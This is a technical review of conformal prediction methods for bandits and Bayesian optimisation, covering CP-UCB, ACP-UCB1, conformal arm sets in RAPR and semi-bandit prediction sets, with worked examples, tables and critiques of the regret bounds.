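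### What the simulations compare

The simulations in the August 2026 revision have three arms and no contexts. The best arm has a mean of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 or 0.05, and the other two have a mean of 0. Rewards are normal with standard deviation 0.01, or follow a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution or a skewed version of it. Cuonzo and Deliu ran each setting 1,000 times and report that the conformal rules had lower regret than UCB1 at every gap, though they show regret only in plots. The rule with λ = 0.5 was the most stable overall, and the rule with λ = 1 was sometimes slow to find the best arm.

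This comparison put UCB1 at a disadvantage because its bonus was too large for the noise. The bonus was 0.1 × √(2 ln t / N), which suits rewards that lie within a range of 0.1. For such rewards, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound as for normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, five times the actual value. A bonus fitted to the actual noise would be a fifth as large, and the bound on the number of pulls of each worse arm would fall by a factor of 25. With a gap of 0.01 and 2,000 rounds, that bound would drop from about 6,080, which is more than the total number of rounds, to about 243.

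Conformal intervals have the practical advantage of estimating the scale of the noise from the data, but other bandit rules do this too. For example, UCB1-NORMAL, which Auer and colleagues proposed in the same paper as UCB1, estimates each arm's variance. A comparison with such a rule would show whether the gain comes from the conformal interval or just from a better estimate of the noise.

The problem of the two drugs doesn't arise in the simulations either. The normal arms all have the same standard deviation, so the arm with the highest mean also has the highest upper quantile, and the same is true of the Student-t arms. The skewed arms differ in shape, but under the usual standardised form of that distribution, the arm with the highest mean still has the highest 90th percentile at every gap tested.

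The gaps are also not small compared with the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and 2,000 rounds, the hardest gaps are near 0.01/√2000 ≈ 0.0002, and the smallest simulated gap is more than four times that. The largest is five standard deviations, so a few plays of each arm are enough to tell them apart. In the December version, Cuonzo and Deliu also report that UCB1 had lower regret than the conformal rules when they raised the gap to 0.5.

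The next table shows coverage against an 80% target when rewards are normally distributed. Coverage for each arm counts only the rounds in which the learner played that arm, and the figures for the two worse arms are averages.

| Gap | CP-UCB, best arm | CP-UCB, worse arms | UCB1, best arm | UCB1, worse arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 81.6% | 84.5% | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| 0.005 | 80.1% | 87.7% | 90.5% | 97.2% |
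| 0.01 | 80.1% | 88.6% | 86.5% | 98.9% |
| 0.05 | 80.1% | 89.6% | 79.4% | 100% |

CP-UCB's intervals for the best arm were about 0.026 wide, close to the 0.0256 width of an ideal 80% interval. The intervals for the worse arms were wider because the learner had few records of them.

The UCB1 columns are a poor measure of UCB1's quality, because its interval is meant to contain an arm's mean, not a single reward. Its 79.4% coverage at the largest gap is a coincidence that depends on the scale and the number of rounds. If one arm is played in every round, then after 500 rounds the interval extends 0.016 on each side of the average and covers about 89% of single rewards. Coverage falls to about 62% after 2,000 rounds and about 12% after 100,000.

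### The portfolio study

Cuonzo and Deliu also tested the rules on daily prices of ten exchange-traded funds from January 2018 to February 2025. The three arms were holding cash, spreading the money equally over the ten funds, and allocating it with a standard mean–variance formula, which trades expected return against risk. The reward was the day's return. Because markets change, the conformal rules kept a fixed 3% chance of choosing an arm at random.

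They added a version that adapts to market conditions. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a series of observations, uses the returns of the S&P 500 stock index to label each day as bull, neutral or bear. The rule picks the arm with the highest upper endpoint in bull and neutral markets and the arm with the highest lower endpoint in bear markets. They gave a similar extension to a variant of UCB1 that penalises volatility.

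| Strategy | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drop from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-UCB | 62% | 0.60 | 26% |
| UCB1 | 22% | 0.39 | 13% |
| UCB1 with volatility penalty | 34% | 0.61 | 12% |
| CP rule with market states | 154% | 1.80 | 9% |
| UCB1 with penalty and market states | 104% | 1.59 | 8% |
| Always mean–variance | 15% | 0.28 | 22% |
| Always equal weights | 68% | 0.63 | 27% |

(The Sharpe ratio divides return by volatility, so higher is better.)

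CP-UCB earned more than UCB1 but slightly less than the equal-weights portfolio alone. In another test, the learner saw the returns of all three arms every day and made no random choices. CP-UCB's total return, Sharpe ratio and largest drop then matched those of the equal-weights portfolio to four decimal places. This is expected from the two-drug example, because equal weights had the largest standard deviation (0.0083 per day, against 0.0056 for mean–variance and zero for cash) and so normally the highest upper endpoint. Equal weights also had the highest average return in these years, so favouring the more volatile arm did no harm.

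UCB1's bonus was far too large for this problem. The arms' average daily returns differed by at most 0.0003, but the bonus was still about 0.016 after 600 plays of each arm. UCB1 therefore played the arms about equally often. Splitting the days evenly among the three portfolios would have earned roughly 25%, close to UCB1's 22%.

The simulations are also easier than the portfolio application that motivates them, because the portfolios' mean returns differed by less than a third of the smallest simulated gap. Cuonzo and Deliu justify the simulated gaps by the average absolute differences between the portfolios' daily returns, which ranged from 0.0037 to 0.0055, but differences between single days' returns are mostly noise.

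The large gains appeared when market states were added. In a bear market, the interval for cash has a lower endpoint of zero, while a risky portfolio's is normally negative, so the conformal rule moves to cash. The extended UCB1 variant, which uses no conformal intervals, had a similar gain, from 34% to 104%.

The paper's formulas leave some doubt about this result. They estimate the state for day t from index returns up to and including day t, but the reward for day t is also that day's return. A program that followed them literally would therefore use part of the outcome to make its choice. The stated method, the forward–backward algorithm, can also use later returns if it runs over the whole series. But the main text refers to past returns, so the code may avoid both problems. The study also ignores transaction costs, which matter for a strategy that switches often.

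### What Cuonzo and Deliu prove

Cuonzo and Deliu state that in every round, each arm's interval contains that arm's next reward with probability at least 1−α. They also note that a policy that adapts to earlier rewards can destroy exchangeability even if the rewards are exchangeable. They use ACI to address this, but it guarantees only long-run coverage over the rounds in which the learner played the arm. Their stated guarantee is stronger because it applies to each individual round and includes arms the learner did not play.

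Such a guarantee can fail even when each arm's rewards are independent draws from one distribution. A learner tends to stop playing an arm after a run of low rewards. The arm's interval then stays too low until the learner plays that arm again, and the next reward may have much less than an 80% chance of falling inside it. The simulated coverage rates hardly reflect this because they count an arm's interval only in rounds when the learner plays that arm.

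Neither version proves a regret bound. The December version does not list one among its contributions, and the August revision leaves formal regret analysis to future work. Cuonzo and Deliu observe regret that they describe as logarithmic in their small-gap simulations. CP-UCB's regret grows linearly in the two-drug example, so any proof of logarithmic regret would have to assume that the arm with the best mean also has the highest upper quantile.

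### Making the upper quantile the goal

In the May 2026 preprint *Conformal-Style Quantile Analyses for Stochastic Bandits*, Du and Xu keep the upper endpoint but change the goal. They define an arm's value as the (1−α/2)-quantile of its rewards, which is the 90th percentile when α = 0.2. Regret is the total shortfall from the arm with the highest such quantile. The erratic drug is better by this standard, with a quantile of 0.83 against 0.63.

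Their algorithm, ACP-UCB1, plays the arm with the highest value of

U + b√(ln t / N),

where U is the upper endpoint computed from the arm's N past rewards and b is a constant. The endpoint estimates the arm's value, and the second term is a bonus for uncertainty about that estimate. CP-UCB uses one number for both purposes. In ACP-UCB1 the bonus shrinks with more plays and the quantile stays, as an optimistic rule requires.

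To compute U, the algorithm takes the empirical 10th and 90th percentiles of the arm's rewards, scores the same rewards against this band, and moves the upper edge by a quantile of the scores. An update like ACI's adjusts the miss rate after each play but keeps it within a shrinking distance of α. The usual conformal proof of coverage does not apply, because fitting and calibration use the same rewards. The theorem concerns only regret. The band between the true percentiles already contains 80% of rewards, so the correction tends to zero as the data grow and U approaches the arm's true 90th percentile.

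The theorem assumes that each arm's rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution and that a single arm has the highest upper quantile. The density of the rewards, and that of their scores, must also stay above some constant h near the relevant quantiles. If few rewards fall near a quantile, the data locate it poorly. Finally, b must be at least 64/h, and the learner must start by playing every arm a number of times proportional to ln n, where n is the total number of rounds, so it has to know n in advance. The expected number of plays of a worse arm is then at most

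4b² ln n / Δ² + a constant,

where Δ is the gap between the upper quantiles. Each play costs Δ, so that arm adds at most 4b² ln n / Δ, plus a constant, to the regret.

The proof follows the one for UCB1, with endpoints in place of averages. After 4b² ln n / Δ² plays of a worse arm, the algorithm can choose it again only if that arm's endpoint or the best arm's is wrong by at least its bonus. Du and Xu split the error in an endpoint into three parts:

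- The empirical percentile may be wrong. It can exceed the true one by a distance x only if the share of rewards below the higher point is at least hx too small, and Hoeffding's inequality makes this unlikely.
- The correction from the scores may be wrong. A similar inequality, which holds for all quantiles at once, bounds this error, with an allowance for the estimated band.
- The adjusted miss rate may differ from α. The algorithm limits this difference directly, so its effect is at most a quarter of the bonus.

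An endpoint can therefore be off by its whole bonus only if one of the first two errors exceeds a quarter of the bonus. For any given pull counts, the probability of this in round t is of order t⁻⁴, so the sum of these probabilities over all counts and rounds is finite, as it is for UCB1.

The constants are very large. For the two drugs, the density of the erratic drug's rewards at its 90th percentile is 0.585, so h is at most 0.585 and b must be at least 109. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound on plays of the steady drug is then about 10 million. The proof would still work with b near 23/h, which lowers the bound to about 1.3 million, still far more than the number of rounds. Du and Xu's experiments use b = 1 and two initial plays per arm, so the theorem does not cover them.

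### When one goal is judged by another

For normal rewards, Du and Xu express both goals as the mean plus κ standard deviations, with κ = 0 for the mean and, when α = 0.2, κ = 1.28 for the upper quantile. Cuonzo and Deliu's indices have the same form, with κ = (1−2λ) × 1.28. The steady drug is better when κ is below 0.25, and the erratic drug is better when κ is above 0.25.

Du and Xu prove that if a policy plays one arm in all but a logarithmic number of rounds, its regret at any κ is n times that arm's shortfall at that κ, plus a logarithmic term. If ACP-UCB1 settles on the erratic drug, its upper-quantile regret is logarithmic, but its mean regret grows by 0.05 per round. If a mean-based rule settles on the steady drug, its mean regret is logarithmic, but its upper-quantile regret grows by 0.206 per round. Each policy quickly finds the best arm by its own criterion, so the linear regret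 is not due to slow learning.

Du and Xu also compare each policy's worst loss per round along the path, which in the example is lower for ACP-UCB1 (0.05 against 0.206). But this comparison matters only to someone who does not know which goal they have. A clinic that cares about average outcomes would still lose 0.05 per patient with ACP-UCB1.

The main experiment has three normal arms and α = 0.1, so the goal is the 95th percentile.

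| Mean | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.182 |
| 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.247 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.172 |

Over 10,000 rounds and 60 repetitions, ACP-UCB1 had lower upper-quantile regret and UCB1 had lower mean regret. The regret is presented only in plots, but the table shows that always playing the second arm would lose 1,000 in mean reward, and always playing the first would lose about 645 in upper-quantile value. As in Cuonzo and Deliu's simulations, UCB1 kept exploring because its bonus was large compared with the noise. The bound for UCB1 allows more than 20,000 plays of the third arm, more than twice the number of rounds in the experiment.

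UCB1's upper-quantile regret rose sharply as α fell, because a more extreme quantile depends more on the spread of the rewards. As α falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the second arm's advantage over the first grows from 0.004 to 0.096 per round. ACP-UCB1 also had much lower upper-quantile regret with heavy-tailed and skewed rewards.

If the same arm is best by both standards, both policies have logarithmic regret by either standard. Du and Xu give a condition under which ACP-UCB1 has the smaller bound, but a large constant makes the condition hard to meet. At α = 0.2 and with mean gaps of up to a few standard deviations, the gap in upper quantiles would have to be at least 45 times the gap in means. The condition compares proved bounds, so it does not show which policy would do better in practice.

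### Which goal suits which problem

The mean is the right goal when rewards add up, as with sales from an advertisement or health gains across many patients. A high score for one patient then makes up for a low score for another, and the spread of a drug's scores matters only because it makes the mean harder to estimate.

An upper quantile suits a search in which only the best results count. Suppose the two drugs were two methods of producing candidate molecules, and a laboratory could make several and keep the best. With ten candidates, the best would score about 0.65 on average with the steady method and 0.91 with the erratic one. Even with two candidates, the averages would be 0.56 and 0.62. In a clinic every patient's result counts, so preferring the erratic drug for its spread would be hard to defend.

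A lower quantile is appropriate when a bad outcome does harm that good outcomes elsewhere cannot repair. About 20% of patients on the erratic drug score below 0.2, compared with 0.1% on the steady drug. Cuonzo and Deliu compare the rule with λ = 1 to value at risk, which in finance is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a given small probability. Like value at risk, a lower endpoint does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are, so at α = 0.2 the worst tenth of outcomes could become much worse without changing the choice.

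### Conformal sets in Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation faces the same problem with a continuous range of choices, such as doses or chemical designs. The learner fits a probabilistic model of an unknown function and tests the point with the highest value of an *acquisition function*, which measures how useful a test there would be. The UCB acquisition function is the model's predicted mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

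Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2022; published at AISTATS 2023) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* that a prediction set mixes two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the learner's ignorance of the function, which more data reduces, and *aleatoric* uncertainty is noise in the outcomes, which remains. An optimistic rule that treats them alike can keep choosing points only because measurements there are noisy.

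Stanton and colleagues use the conformal set only indirectly. For a candidate point, the learner considers many possible outcomes and computes the model's posterior over the function given each one. An ordinary Bayesian model averages these posteriors, weighting each by the predicted probability of its outcome. They instead divide a total weight of 1−α equally among the outcomes inside the conformal set, and divide α among those outside in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The acquisition function then uses the averaged posterior, not the range of outcomes.

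The erratic drug shows why this removes most of the noise. If the first 99 patients average 0.45, a hundredth who scores 0.83, the top of the interval, raises the average by only 0.004. The mean can therefore be fairly certain even when individual outcomes vary widely.

The method also corrects for the learner's tendency to test points unlike those in its data. It weights each past point by how likely the acquisition function is to choose it now, relative to how common such points are in the data. The weights and the acquisition function depend on each other, so the method updates them alternately. In effect, the conformal sets discourage tests far from existing data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. Their role in CP-UCB is nearly the opposite, because there a wide interval makes the learner more likely to choose an action.

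Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage guarantee does not apply to data that the learner chose itself, so their evidence for coverage is experimental. On two test functions with 20 input variables and 25 trials each, conformal coverage at the points tested stayed close to its target, while the coverage of ordinary Bayesian intervals varied widely. The ordinary intervals had looked reasonable on random held-out data, so a routine check would have missed the problem. The methods found good points about equally fast. On two further tasks, where the noise varied from place to place, the conformal method found better solutions than two methods designed for such noise. Stanton and colleagues leave regret bounds as an open question.

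A simpler approach is to correct the model's probabilities and leave the acquisition function as it is. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021) compares the model's predicted quantiles with how often outcomes fell below them, and adjusts the quantiles to match. A UCB at the 90% level should then lie above the outcome about 90% of the time. The correction is harmless if measurements have no noise, because the outcome then equals the function's value. With noise, the bound includes variation that more data cannot remove, as in CP-UCB.

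*Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) reports experiments with this kind of correction on four standard function-minimization problems. The results are averages over five runs, with the spread across runs in brackets.

| Function | Uncorrected model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 2 variables | 9.9 (3.5) | 8.3 (3.4) |
| Six-hump, 2 variables | −0.38 (0.15) | −1.03 (0.002) |
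| Ackley, 10 variables | 14.6 (0.6) | 10.9 (2.3) |
| Alpine, 10 variables | 13.9 (1.8) | 12.2 (1.6) |

The corrected model reached a lower average on all four problems. The improvement is clear on the six-hump function and the larger Ackley problem, but on the other two it is no greater than the spread between runs, and five runs are too few to rule out chance.

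## Can a set of plausible best arms give a regret guarantee?

A doctor choosing between drugs needs to know which ones could still be best for the next patient, rather than a range for that patient's score. Unlike a prediction interval, the set of such drugs can keep shrinking as data accumulate, down to a single drug, even if patients' scores vary widely. In *Proportional Response* (NeurIPS 2023), Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues build such sets, which they call *conformal arm sets*, and prove regret bounds for an algorithm that uses them to explore.

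### Keeping every arm close to the best

Suppose the clinic now compares 12 drugs. For one patient, its model f̂ predicts a mean reward of 0.70 for drug A, 0.55 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.20 for each of the other nine. The basic set keeps every drug whose prediction is within a tolerance of the best one:

C̃(x, ζ) = {a : max f̂(x, ·) − f̂(x, a) ≤ U/ζ}.

Here U reflects the model's error, and ζ is the permitted miss rate, the counterpart of α. With U = 0.02 and ζ = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.2 and the set contains A and B. At ζ = 0.05 the tolerance is 0.4 and the set also includes C. At ζ = 0.02 the tolerance is 1, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the set includes every drug.

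The learner works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before, and fits a new model after each. The sets for epoch m use all the models so far:

C̄_m(x, ζ) = the intersection of C̃_j(x, ζ/(2j²)) for j = 1, …, m.

To stay in the set, a drug must be within 2j²U_j/ζ of the best prediction under every model j. The factors 2j² divide the permitted miss rate among the models, which works because 1/(2j²) summed over all j is about 0.82, less than 1. They also widen the tolerances. With U = 0.02 and ζ = 0.1, the first epoch's tolerance is 0.4 instead of the 0.2 it would be without the factor. If the models disagree, there may be no drug that passes every test, so the final set C_m always includes the drug that the current model predicts is best.

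### Why the best arm is usually in the set

Suppose a policy π recommends one drug for each patient. Under model j, the recommended drug's prediction falls short of the best prediction for that patient by zero or more. The average shortfall over patients is the policy's *estimated regret*, Reg_j(π).

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average μ exceeds c with probability at most μ/c. If it exceeded c more often, those cases alone would push the average above μ. So if a policy's estimated regret is 0.02, its shortfall exceeds 0.2 for at most 10% of patients. The basic set with U = 0.02 and ζ = 0.1 therefore contains the policy's recommendation for at least 90% of patients.

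A recommendation can be outside the final set only if at least one model excludes it. Adding up the Markov bounds gives

P(π(x) is not in C_m(x, ζ)) ≤ ζ × Σ_j Reg_j(π) / (2j²U_j).

If Reg_j(π) is at most U_j for every model, the sum is at most 0.82 and the set misses the recommendation at a rate below ζ.

The inequality holds for any policy and any models, however bad. It is harder to show that the best policy π* has an estimated regret of at most U_j. For this, the proof uses the *cover* of a policy,

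V(p, π) = the average over patients of 1 / p(π(x) | x),

where p(a | x) is the propensity of arm a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a model's error in valuing π is at most the square root of the cover times the model's mean squared error. With a cover of 4 and a mean squared error of 0.0001, this is 0.02.

The argument then proceeds epoch by epoch. If the learner has played the best policy's arms often enough, its next model estimates that policy's value accurately. The next sets then usually contain those arms, so the learner keeps playing them. Let v be the algorithm's upper bound on the cover of π*, and let ξ be the bound on the squared error. The proof bounds the estimated regret of π* by 18.5√(vξ), just below the algorithm's setting of U = 20√(vξ).

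Adaptive data collection is not a problem here because the learner keeps its exploration probabilities fixed within each epoch and fits each model only on records from a single epoch. Given the earlier epochs, these records are independent draws. However, each fit ignores all older records.

### What the word "conformal" covers

This proof does not use the rank argument behind ordinary conformal prediction. That argument would require a score for how badly each past patient's best drug fitted the model, but the clinic never learns which drug was best. The tolerance therefore comes from a theoretical bound on the model's error rather than from calibration data. If the model's error exceeds that bound, the sets can miss the best drug at a rate well above ζ. With split conformal prediction, a worse model would only make the intervals wider.

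Like conformal prediction, the sets guarantee only marginal coverage, so a set with ζ = 0.1 may miss the best drug for the same tenth of patients every time. Unlike conformal sets for outcomes, they do not have to allow for noise in the outcome because, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out, a patient's best arm is fixed once the context is known.

They also compare the sets with the confidence intervals that UCB-type algorithms compute at each context. For some classes of models, the width of those intervals grows exponentially with the complexity of the class. The intervals often take a lot of computation, and they require the class to contain the true mean reward function, an assumption called *realizability*. Arm sets avoid these problems by not requiring coverage at every context.

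Markov's inequality also gives a crude bound. If the best policy's shortfall is 0.02 for every patient, the basic set in the example never misses. The bound is tight only when the shortfall is just over 0.2 for a tenth of patients and zero for the rest. Lowering the miss rate by reducing ζ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the tolerance 100 times as large, while the same change in the error probability widens a one-sided Hoeffding interval by a factor of only about 1.7.

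### From sets to exploration probabilities

Since any one set may exclude the best drug for some patients, the algorithm varies the size of the set at random. It is called *Risk Adjusted Proportional Response* (RAPR), and it treats each patient as follows:

1. Draw β uniformly between 0 and 1, and reduce it to ½ if it is larger.
2. Form the arm set with miss rate ζ = β/η, where η ≥ 1 controls how much the learner explores.
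3. Play an arm chosen uniformly from this set.

The table shows the resulting probabilities for the patient above, if a single model determines the set and the tolerance is 0.02/ζ.

| Drug | Predicted reward | Probability, η = 1 | Probability, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| B | 0.55 | 4.6% | 13.7% |
| C | 0.40 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Each of the other nine | 0.20 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

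Raising η from 1 to 3 triples the probability of every drug except A. Under the model, it also triples the expected loss on this patient, from about 0.026 to 0.077. But if the model is wrong and B is the best drug for this patient, the patient's contribution to the cover, 1/p, falls from 22 to 7.3, and the clinic can estimate the best policy's value much more precisely.

For an arm outside the smallest set, 1/p grows at most in proportion to the arm's shortfall. The best policy's average shortfall is small, so rare large shortfalls cannot make the cover explode. The proof shows that

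V(p, π*) ≤ 2 × (average size of the smallest set) + K/η,

where K is the number of arms and the smallest set is the one with β = ½. A larger η reduces the second term but makes the sets larger. The algorithm estimates the average set size from held-out contexts and looks for the largest η at which this estimate is at most K/η. The cover is then at most 3K/η, and this becomes the new value of v.

The user can limit exploration with a parameter ω between 1 and K. The algorithm does not raise η above √(ωK/v), which is √(ωη/3) with v = 3K/η. Since η starts at 1, it stays at 1 for ω up to 3 and never grows beyond ω/3 for larger ω.

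### The two regret bounds

The bounds assume that contexts and rewards are independent draws from one fixed distribution, with rewards between 0 and 1. They do not assume realizability, which would require some model in the class to be exactly right. The fitting procedure must have a mean squared error of at most B + ξ, where B is the error that remains when no model is exactly right and ξ shrinks with more data. For n records and a finite class of F models, ξ is of order log(F/δ)/n, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. A second procedure must estimate policy values with an error that shrinks at a similar rate.

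After each epoch, the algorithm checks the new model on held-out records by comparing the model's estimates of policy values with inverse-propensity-weighted estimates from the actual outcomes. While ξ is large compared with B, the check passes with high probability. If the check fails, the algorithm keeps its last exploration rule for all remaining rounds.

For finite classes of at most F models and F policies, cumulative regret over T rounds is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

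√(ωKT log(F/δ)) + T√(ωKB).

This is the best possible worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors, when ω = 1 and B = 0. If B is positive, regret grows linearly. With 12 drugs and B = 0.0001, the second term is about 0.035 per patient at ω = 1 and 0.12 at ω = 12, ignoring constants.

The bound on simple regret improves when most patients have few good options. Suppose that, for all but a share λ of contexts, at most s arms are within Δ of the best. The simple regret, measured against the best policy in the class, is then at most a constant times

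√(ξ × min{K, s + λK + K/ω + K√(Kωξ′)/Δ}),

where ξ′ is the value of ξ a few epochs earlier. The first option, K, gives the usual worst-case bound. Under realizability, the term with ξ′ vanishes as the experiment goes on. With 100 drugs, one clear winner for every patient and ω = 100, the minimum eventually falls from 100 to 2, which lowers the bound by a factor of about seven. The algorithm does not need to know s, λ or Δ.

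In practice the gain is smaller and takes more data to achieve. Because η cannot exceed ω/3, v never falls below 9K/ω, which is 9 in this example. Choosing among 100 drugs uniformly at random gives a cover of 100, so the proved bound can improve on uniform exploration by a factor of at most √(100/9), or about 3.3. With nine or fewer arms, v never falls below the cover of uniform exploration. The term with ξ′ also shrinks slowly. With Δ = 0.24 and 1,000 candidate models, the term must fall below 100 before the bound improves at all, which takes about 1.2 million records, ignoring constants.

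### Why no algorithm can have both

A larger ω lowers the bound on simple regret and raises the bound on cumulative regret. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. The best worst-case simple regret is of order √(K log F / T). Suppose an algorithm guarantees, with 95% confidence, a simple regret r times lower than this on every problem in a certain class where each context has one clearly best arm. Then on some problem in that class, its cumulative regret is at least r times the best worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors. For large T, RAPR's trade-off is therefore as good as any algorithm's in the worst case, up to the same kind of factors.

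The proof uses rare exceptions. Suppose the clinic has 12 drugs and 100 equally common types of patient. A standard drug works for 75% of patients of every type, and each of the others works for 50%, except that one of the others may always work for a single type. If the clinic overlooks this exception, its success rate is 0.25 lower than it could be for 1% of its patients, so its simple regret is 0.0025.

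To guarantee less than that, the clinic has to try 11 drugs on each of 100 types, which makes 1,100 combinations. One failure rules out a combination, and the first failure takes two trials on average. Each trial loses an expected 0.25 compared with the standard drug, so if there is no exception, the search loses about 550 in total. To halve the simple regret, the clinic must also find exceptions that affect only 0.5% of patients. There could be 200 such types, so the search would lose about 1,100. An algorithm with low cumulative regret cannot run that many trials, and without them it cannot rule out an exception.

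The full construction has many separate groups of patients, each with its own possible exception, which produces the factor log F. In the paper, as in this example, the exceptional drug always works. One step of the proof then fails because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of information that is infinite when a single failure proves that a drug is not the exceptional one. Setting the success rate slightly below 100% fixes this step and changes only the constants.

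The conflict arises only when there are contexts. Without them, the clinic would have 11 comparisons to make instead of 1,100, and it would rule out a drug for everyone at once. *Successive elimination*, which drops an arm once it is clearly worse than another, achieves gap-dependent bounds on both kinds of regret. The negative result also concerns the worst case over a rich class of policies. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could avoid the trade-off for some policy classes by using the structure of the class, which RAPR does not do.

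### How large the sets are in practice

The only experiment is a simulation with eight arms, two-dimensional contexts, linear models and 5,000 rounds, repeated 50 times. It compares RAPR at ω = 1 and ω = 4 with uniform randomisation and with linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. The results, which appear only in a plot, show that both versions of RAPR recommended better policies than the other methods. During the experiment, however, linear UCB earned the most reward, followed by RAPR with ω = 1, RAPR with ω = 4, Thompson sampling and uniform randomisation.

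The two versions of RAPR recommended policies of similar value. Krishnamurthy and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some of the sets are larger than necessary. The limit on η could also explain the similarity. Under the published rule, η stays at 1 when ω = 1 and can reach only 4/3 when ω = 4, so the two versions explore in nearly the same way.

The simulation also replaced the constant 20 in U with 1. Even so, the published definition and the error rate stated for the simulation give tolerances above 10 in every epoch, which would keep all eight arms in every set and make RAPR the same as uniform randomisation. RAPR and uniform randomisation performed differently, so the simulated algorithm must have used narrower sets than the definition gives, and the theorems do not cover it. With the constant at 20, the learner would need tens of billions of records before the tolerance fell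 below 1 and the sets could exclude any arm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues name smaller sets as an important direction for future work.

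## How can prediction sets be learned when the answer is seen only if the set contains it?

Suppose each query to a search system has exactly one right document, and the system answers with a set of documents. If the right document is in the set, the user clicks on it and the system learns which one it was. Otherwise, the user can report only that the search failed. This is called semi-bandit feedback. The problem is easier than the clinic's in one respect, because the choice of set affects only whether the system sees the right document, not which document is right.

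Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) study this case in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, published at ICML 2025. They consider a retrieval model trained on one collection of texts and then used on another that has no labelled queries, so the calibration data must come from the users.

The model scores every document, with higher scores for better matches. The set contains all documents that score above a threshold τ, so raising τ makes the set smaller, whereas in earlier sections a higher threshold made it larger. The best threshold, τ*, is the highest one at which the set misses the right document for at most a share α of queries. Regret in this problem compares the learner's thresholds with τ* and does not involve the reward of a best arm.

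### How dropped misses shrink the sets

The obvious method for a coverage target of 90% is to set τ at the 10th percentile of the scores of documents that users click on, but this makes τ too high because scores below τ are never recorded. Suppose the right documents' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that τ* is 0.1. With τ at 0.1, the learner records only scores between 0.1 and 1, whose 10th percentile is 0.19. As such scores accumulate, τ rises and the learner misses more low scores, which pushes τ up further.

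The decline is slow but does not stop. Let c be the coverage in round t. The records contain every past score above the current threshold, because earlier thresholds were lower, and there are about tc of these. They make up 90% of the records, and each new query adds c records on average, so tc grows by only 0.9c per round, when it would have to grow by c for coverage to stay constant. Coverage therefore falls by about 0.1c/t per round, so it is proportional to t^(−0.1). If the learner starts with 100 fully labelled queries and 90% coverage, coverage falls to about 71% after 1,000 queries and 57% after 10,000.

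Ge and colleagues warn that this feedback loop can make regret grow linearly. In the example, regret grows faster than linearly because the loss per round keeps increasing.

Long-run coverage does not require the missed scores, because the threshold update with decaying steps, described earlier, uses only whether the set missed. But the step sizes are fixed in advance and may not suit the scale of the scores. With steps of t^(−0.6) and a 90% target, each hit moves the threshold towards smaller sets by a tenth of the step, which adds up to at most about 10 units in 10,000 rounds. That is more than enough if scores lie between 0 and 1. If the scores are prices and the right threshold is $100, a learner that starts at zero will still be far too cautious after those 10,000 rounds.

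### A threshold that never moves back

The algorithm of Ge and colleagues, called Semi-bandit Prediction Set (SPS), starts by showing every document. Given the total number of rounds T, it repeats these steps in each round t:

1. Show all documents that score above the current threshold τ_t.
2. If the user finds the right document, record its score. If not, record τ_t in its place.
3. For every possible threshold τ, compute the share of recorded scores at or below τ and add a margin of ε_t = √(ln T / t).
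4. Find the highest τ at which this sum is at most α. Move the threshold there if that raises it, and otherwise leave it where it is.

Step 2 works because of step 4. The learner does not observe a missed score, but that score was no higher than the threshold at the time. Since the threshold never falls, the missed score is also below every threshold the learner may still choose. The share of scores below any such threshold is therefore exactly what it would have been under full feedback. The estimated distribution is wrong only below the current threshold, and the learner never uses that part again.

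Because the threshold cannot fall, it must not rise too far, and the margin in step 3 keeps it from doing so. The margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's inequality but holds for all thresholds at once. For t independent scores, the probability that the observed share below the threshold differs from the true probability by more than ε, for at least one threshold, is at most 2e^(−2tε²). With ε = ε_t this bound is 2/T², which adds up to 2/T over T rounds. So with probability at least 1 − 2/T, the sum in step 3 is never below the true miss rate, and the threshold never passes τ*.

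With high probability (at least 99.98% for T = 10,000), coverage is then at least 1−α in every round. This is a PAC guarantee like those described earlier, but it applies to all rounds together and is much stronger than long-run coverage. It requires the pairs of queries and right answers to be independent draws from one distribution. If users started asking harder questions, the right documents would score lower, and the learner could not lower its threshold in response.

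The margin makes the algorithm very conservative at first. With T = 10,000 and a 90% target, ε_t exceeds 0.1 until t = 921, so no threshold passes the test in step 4 and the learner returns every document for about 920 rounds. After 5,000 rounds the margin is 0.043, so only about 285 of the 5,000 recorded scores may lie at or below the threshold, compared with 500 if the limit were exactly 10%. Even in the last round, the target miss rate is about 7% instead of 10%. Average coverage over the whole run should be about 95%.

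Higher coverage targets make this much worse, because the initial phase lasts ln T / α² rounds. For 99% coverage and T = 10,000, that is about 92,000 rounds, so the learner would never exclude a document. It would exclude documents only if the horizon were longer than about 117,000 rounds.

### Why the regret bound leaves out set size

The regret bound applies to any loss φ(τ) that satisfies two conditions. The loss must be bounded by some φ_max, and it must depend on the threshold only through the miss rate, changing by at most K times the change in that rate. The theorem also assumes that τ* has a miss rate of exactly α. Expected regret over T rounds is then at most

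K(2 ln T + 4√(T ln T) + 1) + 4φ_max.

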